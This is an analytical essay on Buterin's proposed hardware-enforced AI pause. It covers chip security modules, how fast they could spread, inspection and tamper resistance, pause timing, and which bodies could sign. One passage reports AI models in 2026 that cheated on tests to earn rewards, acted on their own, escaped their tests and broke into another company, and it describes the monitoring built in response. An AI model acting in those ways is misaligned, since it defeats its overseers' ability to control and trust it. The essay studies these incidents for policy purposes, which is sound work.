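- Consumer devices would stay free. Only the law that defines "industrial-scale" hardware would keep modules out of laptops. Buterin expects the annoyance of going online every week to create strong pressure against extending the scheme. This is his weakest claim, because most phones and laptops are online all day and could fetch the signatures without their owners noticing.

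He also claims that controlling hardware will remain effective as AI changes. If the quality of AI continues to depend heavily on compute, a rule about chips will outlast rules about training costs, such as the one in SB-1047. But if developers learn to do much more with less compute, the same cut in compute will achieve less.

In an exchange that Coinlive reported in January 2025, a critic called the pause naive because nobody would enforce it by military means. Buterin agreed that it would be a daunting task, but thought it less difficult than other kinds of pause because countries would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began. By then the modules would already be in the chips, so a country that wanted to break the agreement would need months to make new hardware and could not do it quickly and in secret. The design does have this advantage, but it also requires governments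 to reach their hardest agreement early, while many of them still doubt the danger.

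## Could the chips be built, installed and checked?

A worldwide pause on AI chips would require engineers to design Buterin's module, factories to build it into nearly every new chip, and inspectors to confirm that owners had not tampered with it. Several research groups have worked on chips that need permission to run, but most of them wanted to stop particular owners, such as smugglers, rather than everyone at once.

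### Permission for one chip or for all

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could refuse to renew it if the owner had obtained the chip illegally.

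Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, suggested limiting the amount of computing instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its own calculations. Designers could add circuits that cap the count at a level set in a licence. Ansari thinks this is the cheapest approach but the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built the counters to help programmers find faults, not to resist tampering.

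Petrie worked out a detailed licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. The licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip, allows it a set number of clock cycles, and carries a serial number so that the owner can't use the file twice. His example allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use these in just under a week, which is close to Buterin's interval.

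A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in or out. This "guarantee processor" could enforce many rules that a computer can check, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Depending on the setup, either the owner alone could change the rules or a group of states would have to agree to any change. The processor could also stop the chip if it missed a required update, which might be due every three months.

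| Design | What one approval unlocks | Who could give it | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | One chip | The manufacturer or a regulator | When renewal is due |
| Firmware licence | One chip | One or more regulators | After a set number of clock cycles |
| Security blocks | One block of one chip | A regulator or several states | After a set number of operations |
| FlexHEG | One chip, one task or all chips, depending on the rules | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | Whenever the rules specify |
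| Buterin's signatures | Every chip | Three bodies together | At the end of the week |

Buterin's signatures would do nothing to stop smuggling, because a smuggled chip could use them as easily as a legal one. Stopping smuggling has been the US government's main reason for wanting such hardware. CNAS suggested promising access to export markets to chip companies that add security features, but the government would have little reason to offer that reward for Buterin's module.

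The module might instead be one setting on hardware that companies built for other reasons. Petrie and colleagues expect early flexHEGs to result from export controls and AI companies' wish to protect their models from theft. A flexHEG could run Buterin's rule, but if its rules can change, whoever controls the changes could later replace his rule with one that stops only one country's chips. Wiring the rule permanently into the circuit would prevent that, but nobody could then fix flaws in the rule.

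The flexHEG designers also suggest that a chip could keep a permanent list of tasks it may always perform, such as running one approved model with its safeguards in place. Because the list would name tasks rather than owners, any hospital could keep running those tasks during a pause without needing an exemption. However, the module would have to detect what the chip was doing, which Buterin's version doesn't require, and nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the list later.

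### How ready the hardware is

Many of the parts already exist. iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses similar checks to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make such parts secure enough to govern AI chips.

Progress since then has been slow. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rated cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long, as ready for use. Counting calculations on the chip was rated as still requiring research, meaning it was plausible but had no working prototype. Ansari placed enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

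The low rating for counting matters less for Buterin's proposal, because his module doesn't count calculations. But his design shares the others' hardest problem, which is keeping a chip disabled when its owner can take it apart. CNAS found that commercial security features generally aren't built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

How much protection a chip needs depends on whether its owner minds getting caught. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering can deter an owner who wants to cheat in secret, because an inspector may later notice the signs. This wouldn't deter an owner who has decided to break the rules openly, so the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently as soon as someone tampered with it.

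Ansari thinks evidence of tampering is the right standard, and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material. That standard suits the years before a pause, when a government caught tampering would face questions from other governments. It is weaker during the pause, because a government that believed its rivals were about to overtake it might break the seals openly, and its chips could be running again before anyone persuaded it to stop.

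Few designers claim that their designs could withstand a government. Petrie intends his security blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, and treats a state openly unlocking its own chips as a more ambitious case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends licences and location locks in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, but only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

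Buterin's target allows for some failures. If an owner unlocked 10,000 chips out of ten million equally powerful ones, the cut in compute would shrink by only 0.1 percentage points. But if modules covered 95% of the world's compute, a country with more than 5% could bring the cut below 90% by unlocking all its chips. The module therefore has to make unlocking each chip slow and expensive, so that someone who unlocks one can't quickly unlock a million.

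### How long installation would take

Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip has a module, while older chips stay in use without one. If the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor g each year, after t years it is g^t times its original size. The part without modules is still the original stock, so the covered share is:

1 − 1/g^t

Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every 10 months. That gives g = 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. The estimate excludes other companies' chips, so g for the whole stock may be higher or lower. The table also gives results for slower and faster growth.

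| Yearly growth | Covered after 2 years | Time to cover 90% | Time to cover 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 56% | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2.3x | 81% | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 3x | 89% | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

Slower growth delays coverage because the old chips remain a large part of the total for longer. Petrie and Aarne warn that growth might slow after 2030, when AI chips would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

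These times start when all new chips have the module. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it would first take one to four years to add such hardware to all the leading chip designs. At 2.3x growth, coverage would then reach 90% between 3.8 and 6.8 years after that work began. Using data on how quickly new Nvidia chips displace old ones, they estimate a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years before equipped chips take over the most advanced AI work.

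If manufacturers started in January 2027, coverage would reach 90% between autumn 2030 and autumn 2033, according to the formula. In January 2025 Buterin was planning for the possibility that dangerous AI might be five years away, in which case even the earlier date would be slightly too late.

The formula also implies that a pause would leave as much AI compute running as the world had when installation began, because the chips without modules are the original stock. Waiting for coverage to rise from 90% to 99% wouldn't reduce that amount, because coverage would rise only as new chips were added. If an AI could already do great harm with the original chips, a later pause would still leave them available to it.

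If owners scrapped 10% of the remaining old chips each year and the total still grew 2.3x a year, coverage would reach 90% after about 2.5 years and 99% after 4.9. But owners who expected a pause would have a reason to keep their old chips, because only those would still run during it.

Updating chips already in use could also speed up coverage. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware licence could reach existing chips within a year, and noted that, based on Nvidia's public documents, the H100 appears to have the security features such a licence needs. If a similar update containing Buterin's check reached 80% of old chips on the day new chips began to carry modules, coverage would start at 80% and reach 90% after ten months and 99% after 3.6 years.

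Owners would have to install the update, and Petrie suggests making installation a condition of keeping the warranty or buying more chips. The update would protect less well than new hardware against an owner who physically tampers with the chip. Chips like the H100 accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer could later sign a version without the check. Buterin's rule doesn't mention this power, but the three bodies' control over the chips would depend on how the manufacturer used it.

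Companies could also add a separate part to existing machines, for example by replacing the network card through which a chip communicates with others. Petrie and Aarne think that outside firms might be able to do this without the chip designer's help. But an owner can disconnect a separate part more easily than one inside the chip.

These figures assume that every new chip has a module. If a share u of new compute lacks one, the covered share becomes (1 − u) × (1 − 1/g^t), which always stays below 1 − u. With growth at 2.3x and u at 5%, coverage takes 3.5 years to reach 90% and never reaches 95%. With u at 10%, it never reaches 90%. Buterin's upper target of 99% would require almost perfect compliance, and the consumer graphics cards he exempts count towards u.

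Smuggling alone wouldn't add to that share, because a smuggled chip still has its module. The larger danger is a factory that makes chips without modules, knowingly or not. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, so a front company could submit a design that left the module out.

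### A few factories

TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS. CNAS names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the most important foreign partners in the supply chain. If these governments and the United States agreed, they could therefore put a module into nearly all cutting-edge chips without the consent of the many countries that buy them.

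Concentration in the chip industry also forces everyone else to trust a handful of companies not to make some chips without the module or with different public keys.

Careful design would make such cheating harder. Factories print chips from a shared pattern called a mask. If the mask includes both the module and the public keys, every chip made from it has the same module and keys, and making a secret variant requires a separate mask. If the factory instead attaches the module as a separate part, it can leave the module off. Including the module in the mask takes longer, however, because chip designers have to plan for it years ahead, and they can't add it to chips already sold.

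Petrie proposes that auditors study the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) compared techniques for confirming that a chip matches its design. They concluded that no technique gives enough protection alone and recommended combining several.

A government that can make its own chips could also gradually withdraw from any agreement by producing them without the hardware, as Petrie and colleagues point out. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing will not stay as concentrated as it is now. The hardware would take years to develop and install, about as long as a few suppliers will still be able to impose it.

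Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, publicly rejected the idea in August 2025. At the end of July, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether the H20, a chip it had designed for China to comply with US export rules, contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that hackers could exploit such controls, and cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American plan for encryption hardware to which the government would have kept the keys.

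Reber's argument is strongest against a hidden switch that one party controls. Buterin's module would be public and would have no "off" command for a hacker to send. But a flaw in the module could affect most of the world's AI chips at once, and Petrie concedes that faulty security blocks could prevent legitimate use of the chips.

Requiring three signatures also doesn't answer the Chinese regulator's concern, because a buyer can't tell from the outside whether an American-designed module does only what its documents describe. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and letting experts from rival states examine it and take sample chips apart. That might satisfy China, but chip companies would have to reveal work they now keep secret.

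### Finding and inspecting the chips

American lawmakers have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export. CSIS lists periodic location verification among the possible mechanisms.

To verify a chip's location, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must come from a chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. The method usually identifies a country rather than a building, though it could be much more precise if the trusted computer were close to the chip.

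In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that would let customers monitor their chips, including where they are. The software can help an honest company find missing equipment, but it does much less to expose owners who want to hide chips, because they can decline to install it.

Buterin's signatures work anywhere, so his module would not need to detect its location. Inspectors, however, would need to know where the chips are to examine them. A law covering only exports would leave out the chips that stay in the United States, which inspectors would also need to visit under his scheme.

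*d/acc* proposes random inspection, which can work with a small sample. If a fraction p of chips have had their modules disabled, a random sample of n chips has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one of them. When p is 1%, a sample of 300 gives about a 95% chance, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. When p is 10%, a sample of 29 gives about the same chance. The inspectors must be able to recognise a disabled module, and they must choose the sample themselves, because an owner who knew which racks they would visit could put intact chips there.

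Before a pause, inspectors would have to examine the hardware, because chips with and without working modules would run equally well while the weekly signatures were being issued. Once the signatures stopped, electricity use would provide another check. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, but this would matter less during a pause, when AI chips with working modules would run neither. A data centre that still used nearly all its usual power would need an explanation, although ordinary processors, which carry no module, might account for some of it. Infrared images can also reveal heat from undeclared data centres.

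*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a draft agreement that would give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips from the start, while engineers develop tamper-resistant modules. It would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025. These rules would let governments act years before the modules covered 90% of the world's compute.

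Inspectors would have a harder job under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues than under Buterin's scheme. The agreement allows people to keep running existing models, so inspectors must establish what each group of chips is doing, whereas Buterin's inspectors need only confirm that the modules are intact. Both plans depend on a nearly complete list of chips, because inspectors can randomly sample only the chips they know about. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory onwards and search for older ones using sales records, power data, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

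## How much time a pause would buy and when to use it

Governments could put Buterin's module in every new AI chip without ever using it to stop one. Buterin has taken separate positions on having the means to pause AI, using them when a warning sign appears, and slowing AI down today.

In January 2025 Buterin asked only for the ability to pause, which *d/acc* reserves for "a critical period". Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this kind of ability "capability restraint" and treats it as one of three things that safe development needs, along with better safety methods and better estimates of risk. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly aims to keep major governments able to restrict further development if they come to think it too dangerous. People who disagree about the danger can still agree to preserve this ability, because having it doesn't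 commit anyone to using it.

In December 2025, answering Senator Sanders's call for a data-centre moratorium, Buterin still preferred building a pause button to slowing AI down. Asianet Newsable reports the rest of his reply inconsistently, first that he thought limits on very large sites could hurt smaller ones, and later that he thought such limits could slow AI more safely without holding smaller projects back. The second version fits better with what he wrote later.

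On 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to Frances (2026). A "yes" vote on 28 of them would limit building through bans or moratoriums. Sanders then called for a national moratorium, and on 8 November Buterin said he disagreed with the "strong emotional reaction" against the movement. He gave three reasons for thinking that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good":

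- Better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two.
- People need the time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats.
- Many things besides AI hold science back, so delaying AI by a year would delay science by much less.

This went further than his December reply because he now favoured slowing down before any emergency. He didn't draft a moratorium himself, and his post didn't withdraw the proposal for a pause button.

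The two ideas conflict slightly, because modules spread only as fast as new chips arrive. If yearly growth in compute fell from 2.3x to 1.5x, modules would take twice as long to cover 90% of the world's compute. A pause would still leave only the old chips running, however.

### How long better algorithms take to undo a cut

What developers can achieve depends on how much compute they have and how efficiently they use it. Suppose a pause divides the world's compute by k, while better algorithms multiply efficiency by a every year. Developers are back where they started after t years, when a^t = k, so:

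t = ln k / ln a

*Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on Ansari's work, says the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls roughly threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks, so *a* is 3. The figure is rough because it depends on the benchmark, and it leaves out gains from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Using a rate of 6 instead shows how much the result would change if progress were twice as fast.

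The formula also assumes that researchers would keep improving algorithms at the old pace after losing most of the computers they test their ideas on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that the pace of AI research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. A tenfold cut in compute would then slow research on algorithms by a factor of about 3.2, and a hundredfold cut by a factor of ten.

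| Yearly gain from algorithms | 90% cut, research unaffected | 99% cut, research unaffected | 90% cut, research slowed | 99% cut, research slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 42 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.1 years | 26 years |

The last column is not a forecast, because it relies on a square-root rule that Gan assumed rather than measured. The rule is least reliable for a change as large as a hundredfold cut. Researchers short of compute would run their most promising experiments first, so they would lose less than the rule implies. But Buterin's switch would also stop most of the AI models that now help them. The true figures probably lie between the two halves of the table.

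Buterin proposes a pause of one to two years. In the least favourable case, a 90% cut in available computing power would keep new models below the level reached before the pause for only about 15 months. For the rest of a two-year pause, models would improve beyond that level, though more slowly than without the pause. A 99% cut would keep them below it for the full two years in every case.

### What his November argument implies

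The same formula applies to Buterin's claim about data centres. At 2.3x a year, compute grows about 5.3x in two years. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would make up for that in about a year and a half. Today's data centres would therefore need about 3.5 years to do what the bigger ones could do in two, which is close to his estimate of four years, "probably sooner". His estimate holds as long as algorithms improve at least 2.3x a year and the shortage of compute doesn't slow that improvement.

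The harm from a slowdown and the time it gives defenders both depend on how long it delays AI. If algorithms soon make up for the missing data centres, people lose little by not building them, but defenders gain only about a year and a half. If algorithms don't make up for them, defenders get more time, but everyone also waits longer for the benefits of more advanced AI. Buterin therefore needs to show that a year's delay helps defenders more than it harms everyone else, and he has to rely on his second and third reasons to do so.

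Some evidence supports the claim that a delay would do little harm. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* observes that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and can use only modest capabilities so far, so most would hardly notice if the most advanced models arrived later. The same article also says that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones. An American moratorium could use up that lead, and developers elsewhere would then build the same systems with little delay.

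Buterin wrote in 2025 that a year of defensive work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no evidence for the number, though emergencies sometimes make people work much faster. Although a ban on new buildings in one county would hardly create that kind of urgency, switching off most of the world's AI chips probably would.

The switch would also take away some of the defenders' best tools. The AI model that helped Mozilla repair Firefox, for example, would have to run on a share of the 1 to 10% of compute still available. Attackers would be short of compute too, but they need to find only one exploitable flaw. A slower build-out would be better in this respect because everyone would keep the machines they have.

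### What the remaining chips could do

A 99% cut in available computing power would restrict AI training far more than a 90% cut, because it would leave only a tenth as many chips running. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If the world had ten million chips of that power, a 90% cut would leave a million, enough for about ten such projects at once. A 99% cut would leave 100,000, and one project would need practically all of them.

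The remaining chips would be scattered among many owners. This would make training runs harder, because developers normally keep the chips for a run close together so that the chips can exchange results quickly. Decentralised training gets round this by having distant sites each do part of the work and exchange results over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers it as a threat to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, because someone could join up many clusters that each stay below the agreement's limit of 16 H100 chips.

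Buterin's rule has no such limit, so a chip with a working module stops whether it is alone or in a warehouse with 100,000 others. Decentralised training would still let people pool chips that have no module, including old data-centre chips and the graphics cards in home computers. Home computers would be an awkward substitute for a data centre because their connections are slow and their owners keep turning them off, but a government could buy graphics cards in bulk and install them together.

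*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Checks on declared chips also don't cover secret data centres. *Beyond Training* adds that a model trained with less compute can sometimes match the best ones if it makes many attempts at an answer or reasons at length. Someone with a few thousand unmonitored chips could do this for a small number of important problems, such as finding a way into a bank.

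A pause therefore works much better before anyone has built a dangerous model than after. *The Closing Window* reaches a similar conclusion about a treaty that limits training. Today's models could keep running under such a treaty, but once catastrophically dangerous ones existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them.

Over a longer period, ordinary devices catch up. Buterin's figure of five years to go from a supercomputer to a laptop looks too short for training, though it is more believable for running a finished model. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it would take about 10.5 years before a single data-centre chip could match the training run of 100,000 chips in the same number of months. At sixfold, it would take 6.4 years. Better chips would shorten both times, but a laptop is much weaker than a data-centre chip.

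### When the chips restart

Critics of a pause worry that progress would jump when it ended. Factories would keep making chips while existing chips sat idle, and researchers would collect ideas they couldn't yet try at full scale. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggests that AI may be more prone to this than other inventions because its progress may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses, while most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself. Precautions developed during the pause would then have to work on much stronger models that nobody had been able to study.

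This is a good objection to Buterin's version, because the signatures it requires would turn all the chips back on at once. Ending a 90% cut would immediately multiply the available compute by ten.

How far behind developers would still be at that moment depends on what else had stopped. Take a two-year pause with a 90% cut, in a world where compute would otherwise grow 2.3x a year and algorithms would improve threefold:

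- If chip production and research on algorithms both carried on at full speed, developers would restart with everything they would have had without the pause. They would be behind only by the months it takes to train the models they had missed.
- If research slowed by 3.2 times, as the square-root rule implies, they would restart about nine months behind.
- If factories also stopped making AI chips, they would restart about 20 months behind.

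Defenders get the two years of the pause in all three cases. Most of the delay remains after the restart only in the last case, where the factories stop, and Buterin doesn't propose stopping them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes stopping them as feasible as a last resort because production is concentrated. For instance, only three firms make the memory that advanced AI chips need.

The three bodies could also restore compute gradually by approving one week in ten, then two in ten, and so on. At the first rate, a training run that needs five months of continuous work would take about 50 months.

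Idle chips also make it easier to break the agreement. Gan models two rival countries that pause together while their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the weaker country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. After two years of pausing, it would take only 5.7 months, because it would have many more chips. The leader must notice and respond within that time, so monitoring must become more thorough and more expensive as the pause goes on.

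In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months, which falls inside Buterin's range of one to two years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes any agreement unworkable from the first day. A weaker country with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration based on assumed costs and benefits for each country, and his model does not include modules that a cheat must first disable. The exact month deserves little weight, but the reason for the deadline applies to any pause in which the factories keep working.

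A country that paused alone would be worse off. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the leader would need 35.5 months of safety research before it could resume development without exceeding its chosen risk limit, but its lead would allow only 12.

### The hardwired pause

The researchers who proposed a hardwired pause in October 2026 would start with the chip factories. Training a model requires some operations that running it does not, and Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts these operations. Some of the chips could also have one approved model built permanently into their circuits. Such chips already exist, according to Mint, but they have limited appeal because the built-in model is soon outdated. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

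The change would take years, and governments would have to find and monitor the chips that can already train models. Fithian thinks they could find nearly all of them, because businesses report such expensive equipment to claim tax deductions. He admits that the tools for checking what those chips are doing are still under development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a quicker stopgap of requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. That needs no new hardware, but someone would have to check that companies obeyed.

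According to the proposal for a hardwired pause, it could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, it would rise about 59,000 times in ten years, and a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need two. If research on algorithms were 3.2 times slower, the project would need about 3,100 chips, which is still few enough to hide. If it were ten times slower, the project would need about 33,000.

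A ten-year pause probably has to restrict research as well as chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says this may be necessary, depending on how capable AI has become. Research restrictions would be hard to enforce while existing models keep running, because people could use those models to do the research. One method in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is to have software scan every prompt and reply for signs of forbidden work. Buterin's shorter pause would not need this kind of monitoring.

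*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, lists other difficulties. Cheating may get easier to hide as algorithms improve, and American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for a long agreement. Companies whose models were already approved could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. The article also proposes "scientific preserves", internationally supervised sites where researchers could still use training-capable chips for openly declared work.

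| | Soft pause | Hardwired pause | Data-centre moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training and use on most AI chips | Training of new frontier models | Construction of new data centres |
| Length | One to two years | About ten years | Until voters or lawmakers lift it |
| How it takes effect | Within a week, once the modules are in place | Through inspection at first, then through new chips | Gradually, as sites go unbuilt |
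| How it ends | All the chips restart together | Factories go back to making training chips | Builders start again |

The hardwired pause and the moratorium would both be slow to reverse. This makes a sudden jump less likely and gives an impatient government less to gain by leaving, but it also prevents anyone from quickly correcting a mistake. The soft pause is easy to reverse if all three bodies agree. If they don't, the chips stay off, because the signature rule doesn't enforce Buterin's intended two-year limit. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that the machinery of a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny, and critics with that concern would want the limit in writing.

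### What would count as a warning sign

Buterin's condition for stopping the chips would require the three bodies to judge how close an AI was to superintelligence and how much worse its behaviour might get, but he offers no test for either.

The AI companies had to make similar judgements in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, eleven days after deciding to treat a new model's abilities as potentially critical, according to Forkast. Forkast also mentions signs of "various degrees of misalignment", capabilities that had advanced faster than expected, and models at several companies acting on their own during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed their training methods, Fortune (2026) reports. Models that learn by trial and error to earn a reward sometimes earn it in ways their trainers never intended, such as cheating on a test.

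None of this had caused a catastrophe, and it is hard to say whether it would have met Buterin's condition. I think it should have counted as a warning, since models had escaped their tests and broken into another company. But OpenAI had missed the earlier signs in May, so three international bodies that relied on it for information would have kept signing until well into July.

OpenAI has since installed tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic says it has built something similar. Buterin's weekly-signature scheme is far slower, but it has the same useful default of stopping the machine when people do nothing. Good detection takes a lot of compute, and Forkast puts OpenAI's monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used for the work it supervises.

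The three bodies could agree beforehand on a test for when to pause. Under a scheme called *Coordinated Pausing*, all the leading developers would stop certain work whenever one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. They would resume after analysing the capabilities and taking adequate precautions. A written rule like this would make it easier for an official to withhold a signature after a hundred weeks of routine approvals. It would also set the conditions for restarting the chips, which Buterin's proposal doesn't. However, a list of dangerous capabilities could go out of date as quickly as the cost thresholds in SB-1047.

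Waiting for an unmistakable sign is also risky, because the later a pause begins, the less time a cheat needs to reach a dangerous capability. *AI breakout time* argues that going from 80% to 100% of the way there takes less time than going from 60% to 80%, because AI models now help to develop their successors. Yet it's hard to get governments to agree to an early pause. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but the American and Chinese governments still hadn't agreed to slow AI by regulation when Nautilus interviewed Fithian and Holliday.

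In September 2026, company leaders called for rules to "pace the frontier" rather than a pause. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try negotiating a slowdown with China. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and he doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to give a superintelligent AI the right aims.

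If Lifland is right, Buterin's pause would end too soon to make superintelligence safe, however well the three bodies timed it. Buterin wants the time mainly for building defences, and some of those could be built in two years. Software companies could fix a large part of their backlog, and governments could put virus monitors in the busiest airports. Installing air filters in most of the world's buildings would take much longer, so that work would have to start before any warning sign appeared.

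## Who would hold the keys, and whom the limit would bind

*d/acc* specifies only that the three organisations approving the chips each week should be "major international bodies", at least one of them without military ties. Buterin is more definite that a limit should bind everyone equally. Governments would have to settle who holds the keys and whom the limit binds before any factory could build the three public keys into a chip.

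### Candidates for the three signatures

A signer must be able to refuse when a powerful government wants the chips to run. It must also reach a decision every week and have a way to know what the most advanced AI systems are doing.

The UN Security Council can meet within hours, and its decisions can bind every UN member. But it is not independent of the great powers, because China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution. If each weekly signature required a Council resolution, any one of the five could stop the world's AI. If a UN official signed each week unless the Council voted to stop, any one of the five could block the Council from ordering a pause.

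In the online discussion of Kokotajlo's comments on Buterin, Noah Weinberger, a political science student, argued that the UN Security Council veto puts a binding treaty on AGI far out of reach. This overstates the problem, because countries can conclude a treaty without the Council, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The veto is still a good reason not to make the Council one of the bodies whose signatures would keep AI hardware running.

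The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspectors, laboratories and decades of practice at checking what governments declare. Its board of 35 countries normally meets only a few times a year, so the director general would have to sign most weeks under standing instructions. The agency also depends on governments for access. Iran suspended cooperation with it in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. If an AI power did the same, the agency would have to decide each week with little evidence. But it could refuse to sign, a response it lacks in nuclear disputes, and so stop that country's chips along with everyone else's.

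The World Health Organization could serve as the non-military body, though its record on speed is discouraging. In January 2020 its emergency committee met for two days and split over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency. The organisation declared one a week later. Governments can also threaten its funding. The United States, long its largest funder, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave.

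Governments could instead create new bodies for the purpose. Their officials could serve single long terms, and members could fund an endowment in advance so that nobody could threaten to cut the budget after an unwelcome decision. The three signers would also need different funders, because a government that pays for two of them could pressure both.

### One refusal or two

All three bodies must agree to keep the chips running, so any one of them can stop the chips. Buterin needs only one signer without military ties, because that signer could still refuse if the other two sided with their armed forces.

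The drawback of requiring every body to sign each week is the risk of accidental stops. Suppose each body signs on time with probability 0.99, which means missing about one week every two years. The chance that all 156 signatures in a year arrive on time is 0.99^156, or about 21%, so an accidental stop would occur in about 79% of years. At 0.9999, it would occur in about 1.5% of years, but each body could miss only one week in about 192 years, which is longer than most organisations have existed.

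If any two of the three signatures were enough, the figure would fall to 1.5% with bodies that are only 99% reliable. The chips would then stop by accident only if two bodies failed in the same week, which has a chance of about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%.

The drawback is that two bodies would have to withhold their signatures to cause a pause. Suppose a real danger appears, and each body has a 30% chance of recognising it and refusing to sign that week. The chance of a pause is 66% (1 − 0.7³) if all three signatures are required, but only 22% if two of the three are enough.

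| Rule | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Years with an accidental stop, at 0.99 | Chance of a pause in a week of real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | One | 79% | 66% |
| 2-of-3 | Two | 1.5% | 22% |
| 1-of-3 | Three | 0.005% | 3% |

These figures assume that the bodies fail and decide independently of each other. Three bodies that rely on the same company's reports will tend to miss the same danger. The 66% would then fall towards 30%, and 3-of-3 would lose much of its advantage.

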